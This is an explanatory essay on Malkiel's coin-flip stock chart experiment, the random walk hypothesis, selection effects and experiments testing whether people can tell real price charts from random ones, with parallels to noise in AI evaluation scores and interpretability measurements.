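# Malkiel's coin-flip stock chart and the reading of trends into noisy AI evaluation and interpretability data

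## Background: random data, charts and AI measurements

A chartist, or technical analyst, forecasts prices from the shapes in charts of past prices. In *A Random Walk Down Wall Street*, the economist Burton Malkiel describes an experiment in which a chartist urged him to buy a stock immediately, though its chart came from coin tosses. AI researchers also look for patterns in test scores, training curves and numbers recorded inside neural networks. Chance affects all of these, so researchers may also mistake random variation for a trend.

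### Chartists and the random walk hypothesis

In *Technical and Fundamental Analysis*, Malkiel, a critic of charting, describes the two principles chartists work from. The first is that the market price already reflects everything there is to know about a company's earnings and prospects, so a chart of price and trading volume holds all the information an analyst could want. The second is that prices move in trends, so a rising stock tends to keep rising. A strict chartist therefore does not care what business the company is in. John Magee, one of the first chartists, boarded up his office windows in Springfield, Massachusetts, so that not even the weather could influence him.

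Chartists look for recognisable shapes in price charts. Two lines drawn along the tops and bottoms of a rising price form a "channel", which chartists take as a sign that the rise will continue. A peak with a lower peak on either side forms a "head and shoulders", and chartists sell if the price then falls below the line under the shoulders.

Malkiel admits that he has never understood why charting should work, but he offers some mechanisms on the chartists' behalf. Investors may join a rise because they see one. News may reach insiders first, then their friends, then professionals and finally the public, so the price climbs in stages. People also remember what they paid, so those who bought at $50 and watched the price sink to $40 may sell as soon as it returns to $50, which would make $50 a kind of ceiling. Each mechanism is possible and would leave traces in past prices, but we need data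 to tell whether those traces exist.

The random walk hypothesis is the claim that they do not, or not to any useful extent. A random walk is a series whose level is the running sum of random steps, each independent of the earlier ones. For example, a man might toss a coin before every step and go east on heads and west on tails. If his steps are *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ, each +1 or −1, his position after *n* tosses is *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ. His average position is his starting point, but his typical distance from it (the standard deviation) is √*n*, which is ten steps after 100 tosses and twenty after 400. Because the sum retains every earlier step, his position after toss 101 is only one step from his position after toss 100. A plot of the steps therefore looks random, but a plot of his position, which corresponds to the level shown in a price chart, has long climbs and slides.

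Fama (1995), in *Random Walks in Stock Market Prices*, reprinted from 1965, gives the strict version of the random-walk hypothesis for share prices, in which successive price changes are independent and past changes don't help predict future ones. Fama calls the implications for chartism "devastating". Malkiel defends the looser "weak" form, which is only that investors cannot use past prices to consistently beat buying and holding. The weak form allows a little momentum as long as trading costs cancel the profit. It is the safer version because Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, strongly rejected the strict one for weekly returns between 1962 and 1985, largely because of how small stocks behaved.

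"Random" here means unpredictable from past prices, so a random price change can still have a cause. Malkiel (2003), in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics*, argues that if prices reflect information immediately, tomorrow's price change depends only on tomorrow's news, which nobody can predict. Elsewhere he invents an example in which the chief chemist at Universal Polymers, a stock selling at about 20, discovers a technique that will double the company's earnings. He and his friends buy until the price reaches 40, perhaps within minutes. Anyone could name the cause of the jump afterwards, but the earlier chart gave no sign of it. A dip in an AI model's test score will likewise have some cause, but that doesn't make it the start of a trend.

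### Null comparisons and selection effects

A null comparison applies the same reading or analysis to data known to lack the pattern being sought, to see how often people or programs report the pattern anyway. A familiar example is testing a new drug against a sugar pill. If as many patients recover on the sugar pill, the recoveries are not evidence that the drug works. Malkiel applies the same logic to trading rules by comparing their returns with those from buying and holding. A rule's profits are evidence that it works only if they exceed what an investor would have made by buying and holding.

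The lineup is a visual test of whether data differ from chance, which *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) explains by comparison with a police lineup. A researcher places the plot of the real data at a random position among plots of random data, then asks a viewer who does not know which is which to pick it out. With twenty plots, a guesser succeeds one time in twenty, so a correct pick is some evidence that the real data differ from chance. Correct picks by several independent viewers are stronger evidence.

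A selection effect is the bias that arises when someone shows the most striking of many results without the rest. A friend who mentions only his winning bets will seem a gifted gambler. Researchers can introduce this bias without dishonesty, just by trying many things. Someone who tests 1,000 worthless stock indicators at the customary 5% significance level should expect about 50 of them to pass. Malkiel repeats the finding that the indicator most closely correlated with the S&P 500 share index was butter production in Bangladesh. A wide enough search will turn up correlations like this. The remedy is to run the same search on random data as the null comparison. The best of 1,000 real indicators should be compared with the best of 1,000 random ones, because a single random series is too easy to beat.

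### How an evaluation turns answers into a score

An evaluation gives an AI model a fixed set of questions or tasks and marks each answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The evaluation log records the answers and marks, and the score is the average mark. If the model gets a single attempt at each question, the score is its pass@1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats an evaluation as an experiment and writes the mark on question *i* as *s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is the average mark the model would earn on that question over many attempts and *ε*ᵢ is the random difference from that average on the one attempt it made.

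The first source of chance is the choice of questions, since those on the test are a sample of the ones its makers could have written. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes a test of 100 true-or-false questions of which model A gets 50 right and model B 52, with each model certain to repeat its answers if asked again. Another draw of 100 questions would typically shift either count by about √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a gap of two is no reason to think B is better. The general measure of this variation is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured average and the value that unlimited data would give. For marks of 0 and 1 it is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the score and *n* the number of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

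The luck of the draw doesn't matter if one cares only about performance on the test itself. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls performance on exactly the questions in the test "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Most claims about what a model can do are about generalized accuracy.

Another source of noise is the way models sample their answers. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *LLMbench* (2026) explains that at temperature zero the model always takes the most likely option. Above zero, the same model can answer a question correctly in one run and incorrectly in another, and *evalci* (2026) warns that two evaluations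 of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Repeated attempts average this luck away, up to a point. Miller works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance per question (the square of the typical deviation) is then 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the questions and 1/6 from the answers. Two attempts at each question cut the total by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the 1/12 from the questions remains. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness in the answers, but in Miller's true-or-false version of the case it also turns every question into a certain pass or a certain fail. This raises the questions' part of the variance from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and repeated attempts can no longer reduce it.

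A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run or in the sampling of a model's answers. In training, it typically sets the network's starting weights and the order of the data, which can greatly affect the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs that differed only in these respects, and three of them failed outright. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) compared recipes for teaching models to reason in Greek for several weeks before they retrained one recipe with only the seed changed. The score changed by more than any of the differences they had been interpreting. They liken the rerun to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. It is a null comparison, since both runs used the same recipe and the difference between their scores cannot reflect an improvement.

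"Seed" can refer to a training run or an evaluation run. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), an average over three seeds covers three separate training runs. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), which evaluates models that interpret images and video, includes a seed test that evaluates one finished model three times at temperature zero. A model's output usually varies very little at that setting, so the spread is tiny, and the paper cautions against using it to judge whether two models differ.

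These papers also disagree on which source of chance is largest. *VANTAGE-Bench* names the choice of questions. Wang finds that the sampling of answers usually matters more, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the variation between training runs at roughly twice the error from the choice of questions. Much of the disagreement is probably only apparent, because the methods differ, and there may be no general ranking. Wang compares models question by question, so difficulty common to both models cancels out. Kirouane and Petrocheilos removed answer sampling altogether, and their estimate rests on three training runs, one of which went badly.

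### Measurements inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. A language model converts text into lists of numbers, and each layer combines these using weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An activation is a number computed inside the network while it processes an input. A single layer of a language model produces hundreds or thousands of activations for every word.

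A neuron is one fixed position in such a list. Its activation rises and falls with the input, and researchers want to know what it responds to. A common method is to run a large amount of text through the network, collect the passages that activated the neuron most, and look for a theme. This method selects for extreme cases, so the researcher sees only a handful of passages out of perhaps millions.

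A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. For example, to predict whether a noun is plural, a researcher records the activations *h* for many labelled nouns, fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w*·*h* + *b* is positive for plurals and negative for singulars, and then checks the accuracy on nouns left out of the fitting. High accuracy means that the activations contain enough information to tell plurals from singulars, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information.

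A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It approximates *h* as *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a learned list of numbers representing one feature and each *f* is the strength of that feature, usually zero. Training rewards a close match to *h* and penalises the use of many features at once. People interpret each feature much as they interpret a neuron, by reading the passages where it is strongest. Often a language model writes a description of the feature, and an auto-interpretability score measures how well that description predicts where the feature is active.

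A randomised network has the same architecture as the network under study but random weights, so it has learned nothing. As a null comparison, researchers can run the same neuron reading, probe or autoencoder from the last three paragraphs on it. It is a less pure null than a coin because its input is still real text. Different words still produce different activations, so the text's structure may carry over into them.

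### Three kinds of error

The chartist mistook a product of chance for a meaningful pattern, which is easy to do. *The Landscape of College-level Data Visualization Courses* (2024) reports that when teachers show their classes maps of randomly shuffled data, the amount of apparent clustering often surprises the students. A null comparison is the direct remedy because it shows people what chance looks like before they rule it out.

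A reader can also misinterpret a real pattern. Patients in a drug trial may really get better, for example, but for reasons other than the drug. Similarly, a probe may consistently predict a property with high accuracy because the property can be inferred from the input words, even if the network learned nothing about it. More data will not expose this error, because the pattern is real and will pass any significance test. The null comparison must remove only the favoured explanation and leave the rival one in place. A randomised network is useful for this because it receives the same text but has learned nothing.

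Someone who overlearns the lesson of the coin flips may also dismiss a real pattern as chance. A weak analysis alone can cause this error. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, with scores near 50%, an analyst who treats two models' scores as unrelated needs a gap of about 11 percentage points for significance at the 5% level. An analyst who compares the models question by question, and averages over repeated answers, needs only 2 to 4. The first analyst would therefore dismiss a true six-point gain that the second would detect. Requiring stronger evidence lets fewer chance patterns through but rejects more real ones, so reducing both errors together takes more data or a more precise comparison.

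## Malkiel's coin-flip experiment

Malkiel introduces the experiment with a stock chart in which the price rises, falls for a long stretch and then climbs again. He asks how an economist could fail to see patterns so plain to everyone else. He answers that the patterns are a "statistical illusion", and illustrates this by describing how his students made stock charts from coin flips instead of real prices.

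Each student began with an imaginary share at $50 and tossed a coin for every trading day. Heads meant that the share closed half a point (50 cents) higher than the day before, and tails half a point lower. Malkiel prints one of the charts, which looks much like an ordinary stock chart and even seems to have cycles. Other charts had head-and-shoulders formations, triple tops and triple bottoms. One had an upward breakout from an inverted head and shoulders, and Malkiel showed it to a chartist friend, who "practically jumped out of his skin". The friend asked what the company was and wanted to buy immediately. "There's no question the stock will be up 15 points next week," he said. He did not respond kindly when Malkiel told him that coin tosses had produced the chart.

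Malkiel does not say when the experiment took place, how many charts the class drew, or how many tosses went into each. The printed chart is not the one his friend saw. Malkiel's account is the only evidence of the friend's reaction, and he tells it as a joke against chartists, so he may have changed the exact words.

### The formation and the forecast

An inverted head and shoulders is the ordinary formation turned upside down. The price falls to a low, recovers a little, falls to a deeper low, recovers again, and then falls a third time, but less far. The deepest low is the head and the other two are the shoulders. A line across the tops of the two recoveries is the neckline, and the breakout comes when the price rises above it. Chartists take the breakout as a sign that the decline is over. They believe a price needs time to change direction, and Malkiel quotes a charting manual that compares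 a moving stock to a heavy car at seventy miles an hour, which can't stop and reverse in a split second.

Coin tosses can produce this formation if the heads and tails fall in the right order. For example, eight tails take the price from $50 to $46, and four heads bring it back to $48. Eight more tails take it to $44, which is the head, and eight heads return it to $48. Four tails make the second shoulder at $46, and five heads raise the price to $48.50, just above the neckline. This sequence takes 37 tosses. Many others with a few extra wiggles would look as good to a chartist, but after any of them the next toss is still as likely to be tails as heads.

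The forecast was impossible for this stock. A week has five trading days, so the price could rise by at most 2.5 points, and only if all five flips came up heads, which has a probability of 1 in 32. A 15-point rise requires 30 more heads than tails. The fastest way to get that is 30 heads in a row, which would take six weeks and has a probability of about one in a billion. A 15-point move only becomes typical after about 900 trading days, or roughly three and a half years.

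The friend did not know about the coin, but the chart itself gave him reason for doubt. Every daily move on it was half a point, so the 15-point rise he predicted within five days would take an average of three points a day, six times as much as the stock had ever moved. Fama (1970) points out in *Efficient Capital Markets* that under the random walk model, past returns are the best source of information about the likely range of future returns, and only their order is of no use. The friend relied on the order of the moves, which is all that a formation consists of, and ignored their size. He may just have been exaggerating in his excitement, or the chart may have had no scale.

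### Why summed coin flips look like trends

The share price follows the same random walk as the man who tosses a coin before every step, except that each step is half a dollar. Its standard deviation after *n* days is therefore half the square root of *n*, or $5 after 100 days. About one chart in eighteen will be at least $10 from its starting price after 100 days.

These moves look more impressive on a chart than as counts of heads. A stock that climbs from $50 to $55 in 100 days seems to be doing well. That climb takes 55 heads and 45 tails, and few people who saw those totals would think the coin was biased.

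The reason is that each day's price reflects every earlier toss. Across many such charts, the correlation between the price on day *m* and the price on a later day *n* is √(*m*/*n*). The correlation is therefore 0.95 between days 90 and 100, and still 0.71 between days 50 and 100, although the tosses themselves are uncorrelated. If the price is high on day 90, it will almost certainly be high on day 100. On a chart this appears as a long stretch of high prices, and people naturally look for something that kept them up.

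Brealey (1969), in *An Introduction to Risk and Return from Common Stocks*, describes this as a kind of optical illusion, because investors care about changes in price but charts almost always show the level. He also thinks that people looking for order notice the regular stretches of a random series and ignore the exceptions. He invites the reader to toss a coin about twenty times and look at the runs. In twenty tosses, the chance of at least one run of four or more identical results is 77%, and the chance of a run of five or more is 46%.

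Many people would also expect a fair coin to keep the price hovering around $50, with about half its time above and half below. The arcsine law gives the true distribution. Over a long series, the probability that the price spends no more than a fraction *x* of the time above its starting point approaches

(2/π) × arcsin(√*x*).

For *x* = 0.1 this is about 20.5%. The price is equally likely to be below its starting point no more than a tenth of the time, so in about 41% of long series it is on one side at least 90% of the time. Only 13% of them split fairly evenly, with the price above its starting point between 40% and 60% of the time.

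This happens because an early gain doesn't make tails more likely. Once the price has reached $55, it returns to $50 only if later tosses produce ten more tails than heads. Returns to the starting price also become rarer as the series goes on. The chance of being at exactly $50 is about 8% after 100 tosses and 4% after 400. A student whose stock went up early might therefore see it stay above $50 for the rest of the exercise.

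The apparent cycles in the charts, in which a climb is followed by a slide and another climb, have a similar origin. Malkiel points out that in coin tosses these swings do not come at regular intervals, so an investor who has seen two of them can't tell when the third will start.

Fitting a line to the prices is no safer than judging the chart by eye. In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang (1983) studied straight lines fitted to random walks with no trend, such as a coin-flip chart. They found that R-squared, the share of the variation in the price that the line accounts for, was typically around 0.44, regardless of the length of the series. By contrast, a line fitted to 100 separate tosses, rather than to their running total, accounts for about 1% of their variation on average.

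Conventional tests for a trend are also strongly biased towards finding one. They count each price's distance from the line as separate evidence, but neighbouring prices share almost all their tosses, so 100 prices contain much less information than 100 independent measurements. Nelson and Kang found that a standard correction for this problem removes only part of the bias. Subtracting the line from the prices also leaves waves that look like cycles but are produced entirely by the method.

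It is safer to analyse the daily changes. The stock that rose from $50 to $55 had 55 heads in 100 tosses, which isn't surprising because it is only one standard deviation (5 heads) above the expected 50.

### One chart chosen from many

In Malkiel's book, the students' coin flips produce several charts, and he shows a chartist friend one with what he calls a "beautiful" example of a very bullish formation. Retellings tend to mention only the coin flips, the visit to the chartist, and the chartist's advice to buy, so someone who hears only this version would think that there was a single chart or that Malkiel picked one without looking.

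The choice matters because a shape that is rare in any one chart is likely to appear at least once in a large set. Suppose 5% of coin-flip charts contain a given formation. The probability that 30 independent charts all lack it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the chance that at least one contains it is about 79%. With 10 charts the chance is 40%, and with 100 it is over 99%. Someone who believed Malkiel had only one chart would think the result unusual, even though a class of 30 would probably produce at least one example.

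The 5% is only an illustration, but it is probably not far-fetched. *Discovering and evaluating trend patterns in Financial Time Series* (Shine, Gentle and Perry, 2015) describes a program that looks for ordinary head-and-shoulders formations in nine successive turning points at a time. The middle point had to be the highest, and the dip on each side of it had to be lower than the shoulder on the far side. The first and last points also had to lie below the neckline. In random data, the program found a match about once in every 200 peaks. The inverted formation should be just as common in coin tosses, because swapping heads and tails turns the chart upside down.

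This rate is per peak, so a longer chart has more chances to contain a match. A peak occurs whenever a tail follows a head, on about one toss in four, so a chart of 80 tosses has around 20 peaks. Thirty such charts would have 600 peaks and about three inverted head-and-shoulders formations. A person might also accept looser versions that the program rejected, which would raise the count.

Malkiel could also choose from many formations. He mentions elsewhere a computer search for 32 popular chart patterns. If each appeared in 5% of random charts, independently of the rest, 81% of the charts would contain at least one. Real formations overlap, so the true figure would differ, but a chartist with a long list of shapes will find something to interpret in most charts. In a class of 30, it would be surprising if none of the charts resembled a classic formation.

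Selection also exaggerates the size of a trend. After 100 days, a typical coin-flip stock is about $5 above or below its starting price. The most successful of 30 such stocks will on average have gained about $10, a 20% rise in five months. If the student who drew its chart showed that chart alone, it would look like the record of a very good company.

Malkiel wanted to show that a random process can produce a chart that a chartist finds compelling, and one example is enough for that, however long he searched for it. Selecting the chart would be a serious flaw if he were claiming that chartists get excited about random charts in general, because the friend might have found most of the other charts dull.

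### Working, Kendall and Roberts

The idea behind the experiment was already old when Malkiel's book first appeared in 1973. Fama credits the French mathematician Louis Bachelier with being the first to state and test the random walk model, in 1900, and adds that Bachelier's work was ignored for sixty years.

In *A Random-Difference Series for Use in the Analysis of Time Series*, a 1934 paper that Hendry and Morgan reprinted in 1995, the economist Holbrook Working observed that many economic series look like running totals of random numbers. The resemblance was conspicuous in commodity prices, and another researcher, King, had concluded that it was even stronger in stock prices. It had also lent support to a theory that business cycles are largely the accumulated effect of independent favourable and unfavourable influences. Working complained that the statistical methods in general use took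 almost no account of this resemblance. Ignoring it can lead to problems such as the biased trend tests that Nelson and Kang described half a century later.

Working may have played Malkiel's trick on someone as well. The agricultural economist Scott Irwin, in The Back Forty's *A Random Walk in the Classroom*, reports that Working showed his random series to a colleague, who thought it was a chart of an actual commodity market. Irwin tells this story second-hand, but he runs an exercise with his own students that was inspired by Working's paper. They start a price at $10, move it by ten cents for each of 30 coin flips, and then draw on the chart the trend lines, triangles and head-and-shoulders formations they learned in class. They know the odds and flipped the coins themselves, but they are still puzzled by how realistic the patterns look, so knowing that a chart is random evidently doesn't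 stop people from seeing shapes in it. Irwin leaves them to argue about whether real markets must therefore be random.

The Stone City's *Control and the Definition of Randomness* (2004) quotes a 1953 analysis of fifty years of real wheat prices in Chicago by Maurice Kendall, a leading statistician. Kendall wrote that the price behaved almost as if a "Demon of Chance" drew a random number once a week and added it to the current price. He suggested that an apparently purposeful movement over a long period might be no more than "economic Brownian motion", a comparison with the random jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. He sympathised with the economists who he expected would resist this idea.

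In 1959 Harry Roberts of the University of Chicago published a demonstration with both real and random series, which Brealey presents with stock prices from 1967. The level of the Dow Jones index of American shares seems to move in short cycles over the year, but the cycles disappear when Brealey plots the weekly changes instead. Adding up imaginary weekly changes from a table of random numbers then produces a series that looks like a real index, even including a head and shoulders pattern. The demonstration is more informative than Malkiel's experiment in one respect, because a reader can compare the real series with the random one, but it lacks a chartist who commits himself to a forecast.

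At least one retelling adds chartists to Roberts's demonstration. In a story on the investment adviser Michael Zhuang's blog, Roberts has a computer generate random price charts that start at $40 and takes them to the leading technical analysts of the day, who all give strong advice about whether to buy or sell. If the story were true, it would be much better evidence than Malkiel's, since it involves several analysts and several charts. But Zhuang heard it from Larry Swedroe and cites no document for it, and Brealey's account of the demonstration mentions a table of random numbers but no analysts.

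### What one chartist's mistake can show

The experiment shows that fair coin flips can produce a chart pattern that a practising chartist considers a classic. The shape alone therefore can't prove that anything is driving the price. It doesn't follow that stock prices are random, and Brealey says the same of Roberts's demonstration. He treats the resemblance between real and simulated prices only as a reason to test the real ones.

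A chartist could accept all this and still defend the formation. Its value as evidence depends on the ratio

P(formation | a rise is coming) / P(formation | no rise is coming).

Malkiel's chart shows that the formation can appear by chance, which a sensible chartist can accept. Suppose the formation appears before 10% of rises and in 5% of other cases. Seeing it would then double the odds of a rise, so it would be useful even though coin flips sometimes produce it too. If it appeared equally often in both cases, it would be worthless. Only real stock charts can show which is true, and Malkiel's experiment with his friend didn't use any.

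Malkiel remarks that patterns mean as much to chartists as X-ray plates do to a surgeon, and a chartist could use this comparison to defend charting. A surgeon who sees a forged X-ray of a broken leg will recommend a cast, but that doesn't make X-rays useless. One reply is that a forger has to know what a fracture looks like, while coin flips produce head-and-shoulders formations at a steady rate by chance. If random specks on the X-rays of healthy people often looked like fractures, surgeons would have to find out how often before they trusted the plates. The reply is good, but it is weaker because Malkiel used his knowledge of what a bullish chart looks like to choose the chart.

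The situation was also unfair to the friend. He saw a price chart in the hands of an economist and assumed, as most people would, that it belonged to a company. Malkiel doesn't seem to have offered "random" as a possible answer, so the friend's failure to give it is weak evidence about whether he could tell a random chart from a real one. His certainty reflects worse on him. He was sure that a stock at around $50 would gain 15 points, or about 30%, within a week, which would have been reckless even with a real company. But he was only one chartist, and Malkiel doesn't report showing the chart to anyone else. Another might have been more cautious and asked to see the trading volume first.

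Malkiel concedes that stock prices, unlike coin flips, have some momentum. Investors often react only partly to good news at first, so a stock's price may keep rising for a while as they catch up. Stock prices have also risen over the long run, in line with earnings and dividends, whereas the coin has no upward tendency. That long-run rise would be too small to see on a student's chart. Malkiel puts the long-run return on American stocks at about 10% a year, which for a $50 share is about two cents per trading day, while the coin moves the price by fifty cents a day.

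He still doubts that profits from momentum can cover the cost of trading on it, and he adds that investors sometimes overreact to news instead of underreacting, so the price can reverse suddenly. These claims concern how large and reliable small departures from a random walk are, and coin flips have no such departures to measure. To test whether chartists can see them, a researcher has to mix real charts with random ones and ask which are which. *Can analysts distinguish between real and randomly generated stock prices* reports such a test, in which investment analysts could not consistently pick out the real series.

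## Chart readers tested with real and random charts

In *Can analysts distinguish between real and randomly generated stock prices*, Fred Arditti and Andrew McCollough asked investment analysts to choose between real and random charts, a choice Malkiel did not give his friend. In 1978 they drew three charts for each of five well-known stocks, one of the actual prices and two of random walks with the same statistical parameters. The analysts had to pick the actual prices without knowing the companies or the dates. This tested the chartists' claim that the human eye can detect subtle patterns that statistical tests miss. The analysts showed no consistent ability to find the real chart.

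Five stocks are too few to judge any single analyst. Someone who guesses gets 1.7 right on average and has a 4.5% chance of getting at least four. A modestly skilled analyst who picks the real chart half the time would still have only a 19% chance of getting at least four. The result therefore depends on the group as a whole. Arditti and McCollough suggest that past prices hold little or no information useful to chartists, but their test can't establish this, because the analysts may have overlooked a pattern that a computer or a better-trained reader would have found.

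### A game with shuffled prices

Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2010), in *Is It Real, or Is It Randomized?*, got the opposite result from an online game. They made each random chart by shuffling the price changes of a real one. For example, if a stock's changes over six days are +1, +1, +1, −1, −1 and −1, its chart is a single smooth hill. If the same changes are reordered as +1, −1, −1, +1, −1 and +1, the chart is a jagged line with the same starting and final prices. Shuffling changes only the order, so it keeps the average change, the spread and every extreme day. Shuffled charts are a stricter null comparison than coin-flip charts, which a viewer could recognise because a real price doesn't move by exactly 50 cents every day.

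Players watched two moving charts, clicked on the one they thought was real, and learned immediately whether they were right. The prices came from eight markets, including US share indexes, gold, corn and the Canadian dollar. The researchers disguised the markets with animal names. Each player saw about 35 pairs of charts per market and could practise beforehand on separate data. The 78 players made 8,015 guesses and beat chance in all eight markets.

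For the Canadian dollar, 26 players made 35 guesses each, or 910 in all, and got 506 right. Random guessing would get 455 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 15 (half the square root of 910). The players got 51 more than that, or 3.4 standard deviations, and the probability of doing at least that well by luck is 0.0004. Their success rate was still only 55.6%, and it takes hundreds of guesses to establish an advantage that small.

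The same success rate is weaker evidence when it comes from fewer guesses. *What do humans perceive in asset returns?* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2014) describes a smaller experiment by Keogh and Kasetty in which twelve management professors each sorted six charts into three real and three random ones. The professors were also right 55.6% of the time, but that is only 40 of 72 answers. Guessing would average 36, and 40 is less than one standard deviation above that, so the result is no evidence of skill.

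The figure of 0.0004 is probably too small, because the calculation treats all 910 guesses as independent. Everyone who played the Canadian dollar saw charts from the same series of returns, so if part of that series looked unusual by luck, many players could have benefited together. Shared data can't explain the overall result, though, because in four other markets every player saw different data, and in each the probability of scoring that well by luck was below 0.001%.

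Professional experience made little difference. The 23 players who worked in finance were right 73.6% of the time and the others 72.2%. Hasanhodzic and colleagues advertised the game to members of the Market Technicians Association, a chartists' organisation, so some players may have been practising chartists.

### Feedback and other differences between the tests

Hasanhodzic and colleagues suspect that people did well because the game told them after each guess whether they were right. The real chart was smoother than the shuffled one in some markets and rougher in others. Someone who always sees this difference but doesn't know which texture belongs to the real prices can only guess, and may choose the wrong chart every time. A few answers are enough to show which is which. One player wrote that the charts were impossible to tell apart at first, but that a pattern soon emerged and choosing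 then often took less than a second. Arditti and McCollough's analysts judged only five stocks, so they had little chance to learn this way.

The 2014 study, which used new players, offers weak support for this explanation. Hasanhodzic and colleagues compared the first fifth of the guesses in each market with the last fifth. Scores rose in seven of the eight markets, for example from 50.6% to 58.9% for corn and from 69.0% to 75.5% for the US dollar. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of at least seven rises in eight markets would be 3.5%. But the score for corporate bonds fell from 78.7% to 59.2%, a larger change than any of the rises. The smoothness of real prices varies over time, so a rule that worked on the early bond charts may have failed on the later ones. The players had also practised before their first scored guess, so their fastest learning could have happened before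 scoring began. A better test would give feedback to a random half of the players and none to the rest.

The type of data probably matters too. In the first fifth of their guesses, players were right 80% of the time about an index of small US companies recorded roughly every ten seconds, but only 56% of the time about daily values of the Dow Jones index. If Arditti and McCollough used daily or weekly prices, as chartists often do, their analysts had a harder task.

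### Recognising a real chart without predicting it

The game does provide evidence that real prices contain patterns, as chartists could point out, but its players only had to recognise real prices, which can be much easier than forecasting them. Suppose Malkiel's students had moved their prices by ten cents a day in quiet months and by a dollar a day in turbulent ones, still tossing a fair coin for the direction. Shuffling the daily moves would scatter the dollar moves across the whole chart, so anyone could identify the original by its calm and wild stretches, but the next toss would still be equally likely to be heads or tails.

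Real prices do have calm and wild stretches, a property called volatility clustering. In *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) plotted the daily returns of the bank HSBC among seven shuffled versions. Volatility was low and steady in 2005, and the real plot for that year is nearly indistinguishable from the shuffled ones. The real plot for 1998 to 2005 is easy to find because the large moves bunch together around the Russian bond default of 1998 and the attacks of September 2001. A viewer who notices this can expect one large move to be followed soon by another, but the bunching doesn't show whether the price will go up or down.

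Smoothness is more useful to a forecaster, because in a smooth chart a rise tends to follow a rise. Even so, a difference that is obvious on a chart may be of little use in forecasting, because a viewer can judge all the changes together while a forecaster is predicting only one. Suppose a chart shows 400 price changes, and the correlation between one change and the next is 0.2. In a shuffled chart of that length, the correlation typically differs from zero by only 0.05, so the real chart is four standard errors away and a careful viewer could identify it almost every time. Someone who bets that the next change will be in the same direction as the last would win only about 56% of the time, if the changes are normally distributed.

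Burns (2010), in *Some Hypotheses about ARORA, the Financial Turing Test*, reports playing the game mainly by looking at this fine texture. Another player claimed to have used support and resistance lines, the price levels at which chartists expect a fall or a rise to stop. Burns does not believe in such lines and thinks at least one of the two players was probably mistaken about how they succeeded. To test this, Burns proposed replacing the shuffled charts with random series that had the same momentum as the real ones, and predicted that players would do much worse.

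Hasanhodzic and colleagues later tried something similar, with imitation charts that matched the average and variance of real price changes and the correlation between successive changes. Players still beat chance clearly in five of the eight markets, so they must have used something besides simple momentum. That need not have been a chartist's formation. They may have noticed that the imitations lacked the extreme days and turbulent periods of real prices, because the imitated changes were normally distributed with constant volatility.

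An earlier test came closer to forecasting. Each of the 100 questions in Burns Statistics' *The Technical Analysis Challenge* showed 500 daily prices of a stock and four possible 50-day continuations, one real and three random. Guessing would give 25 correct answers on average, and a participant needed 32 to do significantly better. Analysts took the test in September 2003 without access to the answers. Burns (2003), in a paper of the same name, found almost no sign of skill, and many of the analysts were extremely overconfident. They may have done better when the real continuation happened to lie far from the random ones. Some chartists fairly objected that the charts left out trading volume, which they normally use. The poor scores don't show whether feedback matters, because the task was also harder.

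### Trends in prices known to be random

People also forecast from prices that have no pattern. Hasanhodzic and colleagues describe an experiment by Kroll, Levy and Rapoport (1988) in which 40 people repeatedly chose between two assets. The returns were independent random draws, and the participants could see past returns before deciding. The experimenters told them the returns were random and let them check this. Many still formed a theory about a trend, kept it for a while, dropped it and formed another.

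This is stronger evidence than Malkiel's anecdote because Kroll's participants, unlike Malkiel's friend, knew the prices were random. Hasanhodzic and colleagues also cite De Bondt (1993), who found in experiments on forecasting share prices and exchange rates that people tend to see trends in past prices and expect them to continue, even when the changes are very hard to predict.

However, people may not invest in line with what they expect. In *Return Predictability, Expectations, and Investment*, Andries, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) showed participants a risky asset's past returns and a signal that helped to predict returns in some rounds. When participants thought the signal was useless, they extended past returns into the future, but they changed their investments less than those forecasts would justify. A person may therefore see and report a trend without being confident enough to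 bet much on it.

### Whether chart formations predict returns

Osler (1998), in *Identifying Noise Traders*, tested whether traders could profit from head-and-shoulders formations in real stock prices. Osler's program, which used rules from eight charting manuals, found about 27 formations per company in the daily prices of 100 US companies between 1962 and 1993. Osler then calculated the profit from trading as the manuals advise, which means betting on a fall after an ordinary formation and on a rise after an inverted one. The average trade lasted ten business days and lost 0.24% before trading costs.

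For comparison, Osler built thousands of random price histories for each company by drawing its daily returns at random, with repeats allowed. Like shuffling, this destroys their order. The formations in these histories were meaningless, but trading on them still lost 0.03% on average. This happened because most of the companies' shares rose over the period, and the program found more ordinary formations than inverted ones, so it bet against the general rise more often than with it. Anyone who compared the real trades with zero would have blamed the formation for this part of the loss. The difference between the real trades' −0.24% and the random histories' −0.03% was within the range of chance.

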